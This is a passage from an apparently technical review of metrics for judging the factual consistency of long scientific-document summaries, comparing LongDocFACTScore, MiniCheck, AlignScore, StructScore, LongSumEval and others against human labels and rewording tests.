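On LongEval's PubMed labels, LongDocFACTScore's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.29, just above ROUGE-2's 0.26. Article length and subject matter can't explain the drop, because both collections take their articles from the same PubMed data set and LongEval's are slightly shorter, at 3,158 words against 3,777 by Zhong and Litman's count.

Some of the fall could be chance. As *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) points out, a correlation measured on one data set is only an estimate of the true one and needs a confidence interval. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports large intervals for several summarisation metrics, though they shrink as the sample grows. Bishop and colleagues give no intervals, but a standard approximation supplies them. The transformed value artanh(τ) has a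 standard error of about

√[ 0.437 / (n − 4) ]

This gives a 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.72 for 0.61 on 45 summaries, and 0.08 to 0.47 for 0.29 on 40 summaries. The two values differ by 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance if all the summaries were independent. But several summaries share each article, so they are not independent. If that halves the effective number of summaries, the difference is only 1.8 standard errors. The fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

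The labeling method is a likely cause, although Bishop and colleagues don't discuss it and no experiment has isolated it. LongSciVerify's annotators effectively judged whether either of two similar passages supported the sentence, and LongDocFACTScore calculates something close to that. Either method can lead to accepting a result that belongs to another study, or rejecting a correct sentence because the search missed the passage that supports it. LongEval's annotators had the whole article and were told not to rely on the highlights alone, so they could have caught such cases.

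In the parameter study, LongDocFACTScore still reached 0.575 when it scored every passage, so it doesn't need to retrieve the same snippets that the annotators received. This limits how much the search can explain. But the metric still accepts a sentence if any short passage resembles it, as it would with the 98%, so it could have the same weakness as the labels even when it doesn't use the same search.

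Other metrics also did worse on LongEval. BARTScore's correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.22 and QuestEval's from 0.26 to 0.13, roughly the same proportional drop as LongDocFACTScore's. Neither metric retrieves passages, so something other than retrieval probably also reduced the correlations.

LongEval's labels must contain information that metrics scoring short passages miss. When Zhong and Litman later tested newer metrics on both sets of labels, several of these passage-based metrics did worse on LongEval than on LongSciVerify's PubMed summaries, while two language models used as judges did about as well on both. LongEval's labels may be noisier, since freelancers made them and clinicians or medical students made LongSciVerify's, but noise should lower every metric's correlation, including the language models'.

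The summaries also differ in how much copying was allowed. Krishna and colleagues stopped the models from copying long phrases in half of LongEval's machine-written summaries, whereas LongSciVerify's programs could copy freely. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that LongDocFACTScore gives higher scores to copied text, and blocking copying produces more sentences that are correct but reworded. If the language models handle rewording better, this could explain why the correlations for BARTScore and LongDocFACTScore fell while those for the language models did not. But ROUGE-2 depends on copying more than any of these metrics, and its correlation hardly changed, at 0.29 and 0.26.

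LongEval also includes only two summarisers, while LongSciVerify has three. As a result, a metric can gain by telling one program's style from another's in a smaller share of LongEval's pairs, 51% (400 of 780) compared with 68% in LongSciVerify.

These explanations can all be partly right, and the published correlations don't show how much each one contributes. The match between labels and metric seems the most worrying, because it would mean that 0.61 overestimates how well LongDocFACTScore finds errors that matter to a reader of the article. The comparison with truncated BARTScore is weak evidence for this explanation. Reading the whole article should help about equally on two sets of similar PubMed articles, but it raised tau by 0.22 on LongSciVerify and by only 0.07 on LongEval. With so few summaries, though, the difference between the gains could be due to chance.

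Clinicians could test the effect of the snippets directly by judging LongSciVerify's 135 PubMed sentences again with the full articles and summaries. Each clinician would need only a little over five hours, assuming the 15 minutes of reading per article that Krishna and colleagues suggested and the 41 seconds per clause that their annotators needed for stories. If LongDocFACTScore's correlation with the new labels stayed near 0.6, the snippets would not be the reason for that correlation.

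### FactCC in 2026

FactCC is the only metric in the comparison for which the choice of labels hardly matters. Its correlations are −0.06, −0.08 and −0.14, and none differs clearly from zero, but researchers still use it on scientific articles. *A Stepwise Questioning Expert-Editor Multi-Agent Framework for Long-Document Summarization* (Shen and Guo, July 2026) describes a system in which language models playing an expert and an editor question another model about its draft summary. Shen and Guo tested the system on a random sample of 300 articles from arXiv and PubMed, and FactCC was their only metric for factual consistency.

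Shen and Guo cite higher FactCC scores as evidence that their method improves consistency, but they report no human check. In LongSciVerify and LongEval, summaries with higher FactCC scores were not labeled as more consistent. The mismatch may be even greater for Shen and Guo's summaries, because the models that wrote them, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1, probably make subtler errors than the artificial ones in FactCC's training data. LongDocFACTScore is also faster, taking a third of the time FactCC took on the same PubMed samples, and its code is public.

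## Newer metrics re-tested on the same human labels

Bishop and colleagues compared LongDocFACTScore only with metrics published by 2021. In *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, Zhong and Litman compared it with five newer metrics on the same human labels from LongSciVerify and LongEval. They also used news summaries from AggreFact, a mixed collection called DiverSumm, and LegalSumm, a set of 50 summaries of Canadian court opinions that two legal experts labelled for the study. Because the same metrics were tested on summaries of both news stories and scientific papers, the results help test whether metrics fail because documents are long.

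### The newer metrics

AlignScore, from 2023, is the oldest of the five. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) trained a model with 770 million parameters to decide whether a document supports a single sentence. Language models constructed training examples in which the evidence for one sentence lies in several places. GPT-3.5 splits a sentence into separate facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. For the fact that adults took metformin for six months, one might say that they started in January and the other that they stopped in July. GPT-4 then writes a short document containing all these sentences, and further versions that each leave one out and so no longer support the original sentence. Another method starts from real documents and deletes one sentence at a time.

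MiniCheck was trained on these 14,000 examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment data set, and it performed almost as well as GPT-4. Tang and colleagues tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they built by combining ten collections of labelled sentences. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. Checking the 13,000 test sentences cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. However, the constructed documents average under 200 words, and none of the ten collections requires combining evidence from distant parts of a text.

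InFusE, by Zhang and colleagues, deals with scattered evidence by varying how much of the source it uses. They estimate that between 18% and 48% of summary sentences, depending on the collection, merge several source sentences. In at least half of those cases the source sentences don't fit within a window of five. SummaC, which looks for one supporting sentence, can't find all the evidence for such a summary sentence. InFusE works as follows:

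1. It runs an entailment model on the summary sentence and every source sentence, in both directions, and ranks the source sentences by the sum of the two entailment probabilities. The reverse direction helps to find source sentences that support only part of the summary sentence.
2. It gives the model the top-ranked source sentence as evidence, then the top two together, then the top three, and so on. Each time it records the probability of "neutral", the verdict that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the summary sentence.
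3. It stops when this probability no longer falls, and takes the entailment probability from the step before.
4. It averages these values over the summary.

For instance, if the neutral probabilities were 0.50, 0.15 and 0.22, InFusE would use the top two sentences. It used an average of 4.9 sentences on arXiv papers and 2.1 on government reports.

The remaining two metrics are language models. GPT-4o receives the article and a numbered list of the summary's sentences, and answers yes or no for each. The score is the share of yes answers. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B has 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on data made by MiniCheck's method. Its score is the average probability that a summary sentence is supported.

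### A lead that depends on the labels

The table gives Kendall's tau with the human scores, from Zhong and Litman's comparison.

| Metric | LongSciVerify, PubMed | LongSciVerify, arXiv | LongEval, PubMed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| InFusE | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| AlignScore | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| MiniCheck, one sentence at a time | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
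| MiniCheck, whole summary at once | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

LongDocFACTScore ranks first on both halves of LongSciVerify. On LongEval, the two language models rank highest, and LongDocFACTScore ranks below every other method except MiniCheck applied to whole summaries.

LongDocFACTScore's lead over Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on LongSciVerify may be due to chance. On PubMed, it is ahead by 0.06, which is about 0.9 standard errors by the artanh approximation if the two metrics' estimates have a correlation of 0.5. On LongEval, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is clearly ahead, by 0.29, or 3.3 standard errors. The 40 summaries there come in pairs from the same article, but even if they carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the gap is still 2.2 standard errors.

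The metrics that score short passages all perform worse on LongEval than on LongSciVerify, while the language models perform about the same on both. LongSciVerify's experts labelled summaries against retrieved passages, which favours metrics that work the same way. Zhong and Litman also suspect that sampling contributes to the difference, because each LongSciVerify label covers only three sampled sentences. This may make the label a less accurate rating of the whole summary and favour LongDocFACTScore.

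This kind of disagreement also occurs outside long articles. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five recent factuality metrics on 11 data sets for summarisation, question answering and answers from retrieved text. The metrics were inconsistent with one another and often gave wrong estimates of a system's accuracy.

### One sentence at a time

The largest change in the table comes from scoring each sentence separately with MiniCheck and averaging the results, instead of scoring the whole summary as one claim. This raises MiniCheck's tau on LongSciVerify's PubMed summaries from 0.27 to 0.56, and its AUC on DiverSumm's arXiv summaries from 0.62 to 0.79.

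MiniCheck's design makes this unsurprising. The claims in its constructed training data average 12 to 19 words, while a PubMed summary has about 200. MiniCheck also splits the source into 500-word chunks, scores the summary against each one, and keeps the highest score, so a single chunk has to support the entire summary. Usually none does, because a good abstract draws on all parts of an article. When sentences are scored separately, each can be supported by a different chunk.

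Splitting summaries into sentences may not explain all of the gain. MiniCheck's AUC on XSum rose from 0.75 to 0.80, even though the XSum summaries in the comparison average 1.01 sentences and splitting them changes almost nothing. The two runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the program turned its output into a score.

Splitting sentences further brings no consistent benefit. Tang and colleagues had a language model break each sentence into separate facts before checking them. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points and MiniCheck's fell by 1.4, while the number of checks grew two- to fourfold. Zhang and colleagues rewrote long summary sentences as several short ones. This raised InFusE's AUC from 0.71 to 0.74 on arXiv and from 0.54 to 0.59 on chemistry papers, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.49 on news. It also lowered SummaC-Conv's AUC on arXiv from 0.61 to 0.44.

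### Where DiverSumm's labels come from

Zhang and colleagues took all the labels for DiverSumm's 563 summaries from earlier studies. The arXiv and GovReport parts reuse Koh and colleagues' summaries, so they are not a new test of a metric. Zhang and colleagues removed summaries with contradictory labels, which left 146 of the 204 from arXiv and 147 of the 204 from GovReport. Another 90 summaries, known as ChemSumm, are of chemistry papers and come from the 2023 study of calibration sets. The rest are 90 summaries of groups of news stories, from MultiNews, and 90 summaries of meetings, from QMSum.

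Zhang and colleagues converted all the labels to yes or no. For arXiv, GovReport and ChemSumm, a summary counts as consistent if most labellers gave it a perfect score. For MultiNews and QMSum, it needs a rating of 5 out of 5. A summary with one faulty sentence therefore gets the same label as one with ten. Zhong and Litman (2025) studied four long-document data sets in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* and concluded that fine-grained continuous scores can give more reliable assessments.

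The published papers don't give the number of consistent summaries, but it can be worked out from the AUC values. Each AUC is a fraction whose denominator is the number of consistent summaries multiplied by the number of inconsistent ones. Zhong and Litman's AUC values for arXiv are all multiples of 1/2,090, except GPT-4o's, which are averages over three runs. That denominator is 22 × 95, and 22 + 95 = 117 is the number of arXiv summaries left after they set aside a fifth for tuning. Koh and colleagues found errors in about a third of their arXiv summaries, so the 95 must be the consistent ones. The same arithmetic gives 14 and 104 for GovReport, where the 14 must be the consistent ones because about four in five of the original summaries contained an error.

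### Does length explain the scores?

If metrics failed because documents are long, their AUC should fall as the sources get longer. The table sorts Zhong and Litman's data sets by source length. Some results depend on few summaries, as shown by the size of the smaller class, which is inferred from the AUC values.

| Data set | Words per source | Sentences per summary | Smaller class | AlignScore, AUC | GPT-4o, AUC |
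| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSum | 361 | 1.0 | unknown | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 519 | 2.7 | unknown | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| MultiNews | 669 | 6.8 | 9 of 72 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| QMSum | 1,139 | 3.0 | 11 of 72 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| GovReport | 2,008 | 15.1 | 14 of 118 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| LegalSumm | 2,874 | 8.4 | 15 of 50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| arXiv | 4,407 | 6.2 | 22 of 117 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| ChemSumm | 4,612 | 7.4 | 29 of 72 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

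AlignScore does better on arXiv papers than on CNN/DailyMail stories an eighth as long, but much worse on chemistry papers about as long as the arXiv papers. Across the eight sets, Kendall's tau between source length and AUC is 0.07 for AlignScore and −0.36 for GPT-4o. With eight sets the standard error is 0.29, so neither value differs clearly from zero.

The length given for GovReport, 2,008, is doubtful. Koh and colleagues reported an average of 9,409 tokens for these reports, and a character count in a later paper suggests more than 4,000 words for a sample of 17 reports. Either DiverSumm contains shortened documents or its listed length is wrong. If the reports are longer, length is even less likely to explain AlignScore's weaker results on other datasets, because AlignScore does best on GovReport.

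LongSciVerify offers a better-controlled comparison than this table because its arXiv and PubMed halves used the same labelling procedure and the same three summarisers. The arXiv articles are 65% longer than the PubMed articles. AlignScore's tau is 0.54 on arXiv and 0.55 on PubMed, LongDocFACTScore's is 0.61 on both, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's is slightly higher on the longer articles. With 45 summaries in each half, a moderate decline on longer articles could go unnoticed. But LongEval's PubMed articles are shorter than those in either half, and the passage-based metrics do far worse on them, so the choice of summaries and labels matters more here than length does.

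This applies to metrics that process the whole article in pieces. A metric that truncates its input can still fail on long articles, as FactCC probably did.

Small samples account for some of the variation in the table. By the usual formula, AlignScore's AUC has a standard error of about 0.05 on arXiv and 0.07 on ChemSumm. The two AUCs differ by 0.16, which is about two standard errors, or less if summaries of the same article resemble each other. On QMSum, where one class has 11 summaries, InFusE's AUC was 0.52 in Zhang and colleagues' own test on all 90 summaries and 0.40 in Zhong and Litman's test on 72 of them.

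Summary length also affects the scores. A single error changes the average less in a long summary, but the average also varies less because it covers more sentences, so a metric can detect a smaller drop.

A rough calculation suggests that the second effect could explain why AlignScore does better on GovReport than on arXiv. If errors occur independently, inconsistent summaries have an average of 1.1 faulty sentences on arXiv (18% of the summary) and 2.4 on GovReport (16%). Errors should therefore lower the average score by about the same amount in both. But random variation in the average should be smaller for GovReport by a factor of √(15.1/6.2), or 1.56. If scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, AlignScore's 0.77 on arXiv would correspond to about 0.85 on GovReport, where the measured value is 0.87.

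ChemSumm's low scores have no similar explanation, since its summaries are slightly longer than the arXiv ones and more evenly divided between consistent and inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the unfamiliar vocabulary and genre. That is plausible for small entailment models trained on general text, but GPT-4o's training presumably included a good deal of chemistry, and the model scored only 0.62. Every metric in Zhong and Litman's comparison scored between 0.53 and 0.64 on these papers. Because metrics that work so differently all did badly, the labels may be the problem. ChemSumm also had different labellers and summarisers from the arXiv part, so these results can't isolate the effect of the subject.

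Lenient labels could also distort the comparison by favouring metrics that average sentence scores. In a simulation by Zhang, Feng and Zhou based on DiverSumm, some simulated annotators accepted any summary with at least half of its sentences correct. Even when 40% of labels were made this way, the labels correlated equally well with the average sentence score and with the lowest one. Their test on the real labels therefore can't rule out substantial leniency.

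### StructScore: weighting sentences by their place in the text

Zhong and Litman ran this comparison to test their own method, StructScore, which adjusts an existing metric using the structure of the summary and the source. StructScore relies on Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes how the parts of a text relate to each other. A parser splits the text into units about the size of a clause and joins neighbouring units into a tree. At most joins, one side carries the main point and the other supports it. In "The adults lost weight because they ate less", "The adults lost weight" is the main point and "because they ate less" supports it. Units that carry the main point at high levels of the tree get a high depth score.

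Zhong and Litman parsed the 293 arXiv and GovReport summaries in DiverSumm, which have sentence-level labels, and compared 320 faulty sentences with the correct ones. Faulty sentences had clearly lower depth scores (t = −9), so errors were more common in supporting detail. The test treats sentences from the same summary as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is, but the difference is large.

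They also conclude that errors cluster in sentences with a complex structure, but the effect is small. Averaged over their error types, about 84% of faulty sentences contain more than one unit, compared with 77% of correct sentences. A longer sentence also has more places for a mistake.

StructScore uses both findings to adjust the score s of each summary sentence:

s* = s^[(1 + x̄ − x)(1 + αh)]

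Here x is the sentence's depth score, scaled by the depth of the tree, x̄ is the average of x over the summary, h is the height of the sentence's part of the tree, and α is a constant that Zhong and Litman set to 1. Since s lies between 0 and 1, a larger exponent gives a lower adjusted value. The summary's score is the average of the adjusted values.

Suppose two sentences both have a score of 0.90, and x̄ is 0.7. One is a simple statement of the main result, with x = 0.9 and h = 0. Its exponent is 0.8, so its score rises to 0.92. The other is a complex sentence about a detail, with x = 0.5 and h = 2. Its exponent is 1.2 × 3 = 3.6, so its score falls to 0.68. The original metric rates both as equally well supported by the source. StructScore lowers the complex sentence's score because sentences like it are wrong more often, so it will also penalise careful writers who include conditions and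 exceptions.

The other part of StructScore changes how the source is split. AlignScore uses fixed chunks, which in one article cut the conclusion in two. StructScore instead splits each article at the highest divisions of its discourse tree, giving two segments at level 1 and usually four at level 2. Segments that are still too long for the model are chunked as usual.

The table shows the effect of each part at level 1. The first two numeric columns give AUC on DiverSumm, and the others give tau.

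| Metric | arXiv | ChemSumm | LongSciVerify, PubMed | LongSciVerify, arXiv | LongEval, PubMed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| with reweighting | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| with new segments | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| with both | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| MiniCheck, by sentence | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
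| with reweighting | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| with new segments | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| with both | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The best result is on DiverSumm's arXiv papers, where MiniCheck rises from 0.79 to 0.86, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o. On LongSciVerify's arXiv papers, the same change raises tau by only 0.01. Outside science, the full method lowers MiniCheck's AUC on MultiNews from 0.58 to 0.38. On the court opinions, it raises MiniCheck's AUC from 0.61 to 0.73 but lowers AlignScore's from 0.74 to 0.60.

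The gains on DiverSumm call for some caution because the reweighting exploits error patterns that Zhong and Litman found in the labels of all 293 arXiv and GovReport summaries, including the ones they later used for testing. Data sets not used in that analysis are a fairer test.

In Zhong and Litman's example, the new segments should leave the chunks nearly unchanged except in the last 6% of the article, because the first cut falls after unit 648 of 688 and ordinary chunking also starts at the beginning. AlignScore's gain on arXiv from the new segments is accordingly small, at 0.02. MiniCheck's gain is 0.07, but its chunks normally hold 500 words, and the new procedure seems to cut long segments into AlignScore's chunks of 350 tokens. The smaller chunks may be responsible for much of the improvement. Running MiniCheck with plain 350-token chunks would show whether they are.

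On medical articles, the reweighting mostly made the metrics worse. It lowered tau on LongSciVerify's PubMed summaries for all three metrics that Zhong and Litman tried it with, and on LongEval for AlignScore and InFusE. Zhong and Litman suggest that this is because medical articles have a different structure. But the reweighting uses only the summary's discourse tree, so the cause would have to be in how the summaries are written. For example, some of LongSciVerify's summaries contain section labels such as "results:", which could confuse a discourse parser. However, the drops are between 0.01 and 0.03, and with 40 or 45 summaries they may be due to chance.

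### LongSumEval: questions answered by a language model

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, published in April 2026, revive QuestEval's approach with current language models. A model writes 4 to 10 questions about the summary's main statements, together with the summary's answers, and then answers the same questions from the article. The program computes the similarity sᵢ of each pair of answers and counts only those above 0.6:

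Consistency = (1/n) Σ sᵢ · [sᵢ > 0.6]

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and n is the number of questions. With a 32-billion-parameter model and a similarity measure based on exact or partial matches, the method has a tau of 0.485 on Koh and colleagues' arXiv labels, compared with 0.273 for QuestEval.

This figure and AlignScore's 0.54 on LongSciVerify's arXiv papers measure different things, although they look close. Nguyen and colleagues don't mention it, but they must have averaged the scores for each of Koh's twelve summarisers and ranked the summarisers. Twelve items form 66 pairs, and most of the arXiv values are fractions of 66, such as 0.485 (32/66), 0.455 (30/66), 0.333 (22/66) and 0.273 (18/66). The few that don't fit are what a tie would produce. The other taus in this section rank individual summaries, which is harder because the errors in single scores don't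 average out.

With twelve items, tau has a standard error of 0.22 assuming no relation, so LongSumEval's 0.485 is probably not due to chance, but it is very imprecise. SummaQA, an older question-answering metric, reaches 0.333 on the same labels. It would have matched LongSumEval if it had ordered five more of the 66 pairs correctly.

The result also depends on the settings and the dataset. Comparing answers by cosine similarity instead of exact or partial matching lowers tau to 0.182. In a separate test on arXiv, exact or partial matching gave a tau of 0.121 with 3 to 5 questions, 0.424 with 5 to 7, and 0.303 with 7 to 12. The version that reached 0.485 on arXiv has a tau of 0.030 on Koh and colleagues' GovReport labels.

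Nguyen and colleagues also overstate how long the documents are, evidently because they counted characters instead of words. They report an average of 27,193 words for the arXiv articles, but the average in DiverSumm, which takes its arXiv summaries from the same 17 articles, is 4,407. The first figure is 6.2 times the second, and an English word with the space after it averages about six characters. They also report 2,084 words for the XSum articles in QAGS, though XSum articles average about 360. Their highest consistency result for "long-document benchmarks", a tau of 0.683, comes from SummEval, whose sources are CNN/DailyMail news stories.

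## Rewording tests: whether scores change when the meaning does not

The comparisons so far depend on human labels, which are scarce for scientific summaries and can be wrong. Mujahid and colleagues used a test that needs no labels, checking whether a metric's score changes when a summary is reworded but keeps its meaning. Such rewording doesn't affect factual consistency, so if the two versions get different scores, at least one score is wrong.

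Such errors matter because summarisers differ in how closely they copy the source. A metric that penalises any departure from the source's wording will score a program that copies higher than an equally accurate one that rephrases.

### Seven rewordings and six metrics

In the study, which Mujahid and colleagues posted in November 2025 and presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, GPT-4o produced seven versions of each summary. In six of them it paraphrased the text, simplified complex sentences, replaced common words with synonyms, reduced the variety of the vocabulary, made the text more concise, or introduced logically equivalent negations. For the seventh, it inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. Here is an invented sentence after three of these changes:

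| Version | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Original | Metformin lowered the adults' blood glucose, and their blood pressure remained unchanged. |
| Simplified | Metformin lowered the adults' blood glucose. Their blood pressure remained unchanged. |
| Synonyms | Metformin reduced the adults' blood sugar, and their blood pressure stayed the same. |
| Negated | Metformin did not fail to lower the adults' blood glucose, and their blood pressure did not change. |

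The six metrics were BARTScore, AlignScore, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (MiniCheck below), the two versions of SummaC, and UniEval. SummaC-ZS is the simpler SummaC version. UniEval, from 2022, uses T5 to answer yes or no to whether a claim is consistent with the source. Mujahid and colleagues converted BARTScore's log probabilities to probabilities, so its scores lie between 0 and 1.

Five of the metrics scored each sentence against retrieved snippets, as LongDocFACTScore does, while MiniCheck received the whole source. This gave MiniCheck an advantage, because rewording a sentence can change which snippets the search returns, and the other metrics' scores could then change even if the metrics handled the new wording perfectly.

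The study used 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, 260 summaries of science fiction stories, and 100 computer science texts from ScholarQABench. It included no PubMed articles.

The computer science texts are also unlike abstracts, because they average 43 sentences and each draws on several papers. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes how experts made this part of ScholarQABench. For each of 100 questions, they listed the points that a good answer should contain and collected supporting quotes, but did not write complete answers. On average, they listed 4.4 points with 4.4 quotes each. They could revise their lists after reading answers from four AI systems.

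The texts that Mujahid and colleagues call human-written summaries probably consist largely of these quotes, about 19 per question. The one example they print is a series of sentences with citation numbers, followed by a numbered list of problems and their impacts, styled like a chatbot's answer. Nobody labelled these texts for consistency, so it is unclear how much of each the source supports.

### Which scores moved

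The table gives the average scores for the computer science texts.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Synonyms | Less varied | More concise | Negated | Source sentence added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BARTScore | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
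| AlignScore | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| MiniCheck | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| UniEval | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Apart from negation and the added sentence, no rewording changed an average score by more than 0.04. Scores for the legal summaries were much less stable. BARTScore fell from 0.16 to 0.07 when GPT-4o swapped in synonyms, and to between 0.07 and 0.11 for every other version except the one with an added sentence. AlignScore fell from 0.52 to 0.38 after paraphrasing and to 0.42 for the concise version. On the stories, making the text more concise lowered AlignScore from 0.18 to 0.11. Mujahid and colleagues conclude that AlignScore and SummaC-ZS are particularly unreliable across subjects, and that UniEval and MiniCheck are fairly robust except on negations.

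Increases and decreases in scores can cancel out in an average, so the study also reports the average size of the change in each summary's score, ignoring its direction. This change was also smallest for the computer science texts. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that this is because several papers repeat the same evidence, so a reworded sentence still matches some of it.

Length is a simpler explanation. Legal summaries average only 4.2 sentences. If rewording shifted each sentence's score randomly by about the same amount, the average over 43.2 sentences would move less than the average over 4.2 by a factor of √(43.2/4.2), or 3.2. Several scores for the computer science texts were also so low that they had little room to fall. The results are therefore weak evidence of how stable the metrics would be on a ten-sentence PubMed summary.

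The size of a score change is also hard to compare between metrics. BARTScore had the smallest absolute change on legal text, even though replacing words with synonyms cut its average score by more than half. It would be fairer to measure each change relative to the gap between the metric's scores for consistent and inconsistent summaries, but measuring that gap requires labels.

The added source sentence is a doubtful test for metrics that average over sentences. A sentence taken from the source is supported, so adding it really does raise the share of supported sentences. If AlignScore gave the new sentence a 1, the average for a legal summary would rise from 0.52 to

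(4.2 × 0.52 + 1) / 5.2 = 0.61

The measured value was 0.58. The rise follows from how the score is defined and doesn't show that AlignScore misjudged any sentence.

### Negations that reverse the meaning

Negation caused the largest drops. On the computer science texts, UniEval fell from 0.73 to 0.32 and MiniCheck from 0.32 to 0.19. Both also lost about half their scores on the other two collections. Mujahid and colleagues treat these drops as a weakness of the metrics, but many of the negated texts don't seem to mean the same as the originals.

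An entailment model compared each reworded sentence with the original summary, but no human checked all the rewordings. For the computer science texts, the model found a contradiction in 54% of the negated sentences and in at most 3% of sentences for each other type of rewording. Mujahid and colleagues reply that a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning.

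That defence doesn't work for the example they print, a text on simulating fluids with neural networks. The original says that researchers have developed a certain kind of network, while the negated version says that such networks "have not been developed". The negated version also changes a problem that "remains unsolved" to one that "remains solved". The equivalent change in the metformin example would be "Metformin did not lower the adults' blood glucose", and a good metric should lower its score for a change like that.

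The drops are also about as large as correct scoring would produce. Suppose a metric gives 0 to each contradicted sentence and leaves the other scores unchanged. With 54% of sentences contradicted, UniEval's average would fall from 0.73 to 0.73 × 0.46 = 0.34, close to the measured 0.32. On the legal summaries, where the model found contradictions in 56% of negated sentences, the same calculation gives 0.36 for UniEval and 0.37 for MiniCheck, against measured values of 0.39 and 0.40.

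On this reading, AlignScore failed because its average for the computer science texts hardly changed, from 0.21 to 0.20, although about half of the sentences now contradicted the original. However, the word "not" may mislead the entailment model, in which case there were fewer real contradictions. People would have to compare a sample of the negated sentences with the originals to find out.

### Why a higher average is not better accuracy

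Mujahid and colleagues also varied how much text surrounded each retrieved sentence. For the computer science texts, AlignScore's average rose from 0.15 with the retrieved sentence alone to 0.21 with one neighbour on each side and 0.27 with two. SummaC-ZS rose from 0.14 to 0.20 and UniEval only from 0.72 to 0.74. MiniCheck, which worked from snippets in this test, fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Mujahid and colleagues think the general rise suggests that more context can improve the assessment.

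A higher average could equally mean that the metric has become more lenient. Suppose a correct summary scores 0.15 and a false one 0.10, but with more context they score 0.27 and 0.30. The average has more than doubled, but the metric now ranks the false summary first. Longer snippets can easily cause this because they contain more words that might match a false claim.

If most of these texts were consistent, a score of 0.15 would be far too low and the rise would correct part of the error. But the effect on inconsistent summaries would still be unknown. The human labels in LongSciVerify provide more direct evidence for one metric, LongDocFACTScore. When Bishop and colleagues added neighbouring sentences to its snippets, its correlation with the labels hardly changed.

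Godbole and Jia found the expected trade-off on other labelled data. When they ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents instead of 500-token chunks, it accepted more of the supported claims but also more of the unsupported ones.

### Claims that resemble much of the source

Some summary sentences report a single detail, while others condense material from many places. To study the difference, Mujahid and colleagues measured how similar each summary sentence sⱼ is, on average, to all n sentences dᵢ of the source, using their embeddings e:

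Sim(sⱼ, D) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(e(sⱼ), e(dᵢ))

They then grouped sentences by this value and averaged each metric's scores within each group. In the legal and science fiction collections, sentences with higher similarity mostly received lower scores, with the steepest declines for AlignScore and BARTScore. Mujahid and colleagues think these sentences are harder to verify because the evidence is spread across the source. In the computer science texts, many metrics showed the opposite trend, most clearly UniEval and MiniCheck.

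They attribute the reversal to the use of several papers. If five papers state the same result, a summary sentence reporting it will resemble many source sentences, any one of which is enough to support it. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) separates repetition, which makes information easier to find, from breadth, the amount of information a task requires, which makes the task harder. Average similarity doesn't distinguish the two. A claim with a similarity of 0.9 to ten source sentences and 0.2 to ninety others has an average of 0.27, the same as a claim with a similarity of 0.27 to all hundred.

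The unusual make-up of the computer science texts could also produce the trend. Quotes from the source papers would tend to be similar to the source and well supported, while chatbot-style fragments might be neither. The falling scores might also be correct, because general sentences could contain more errors than specific ones, and this can't be checked without labels.

Godbole and Jia measured more directly how spread out a claim's evidence is in a document. They took the share of the claim's word pairs that occur anywhere in the document and subtracted the highest share found in any one chunk. If eight of a claim's ten word pairs occur in the document but no chunk contains more than five, the difference is 0.3. Among claims with a difference above zero, splitting the document into chunks changed Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of claims on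 eight of eleven data sets. The opposite change always affected fewer than 5% of claims.

Access to the whole text may not fully solve this problem. In *DocScope* (2026), a test of question answering on long documents, recent models were much less accurate when the pages with the evidence lay far apart or in separate clusters.

### Surface features and real corrections

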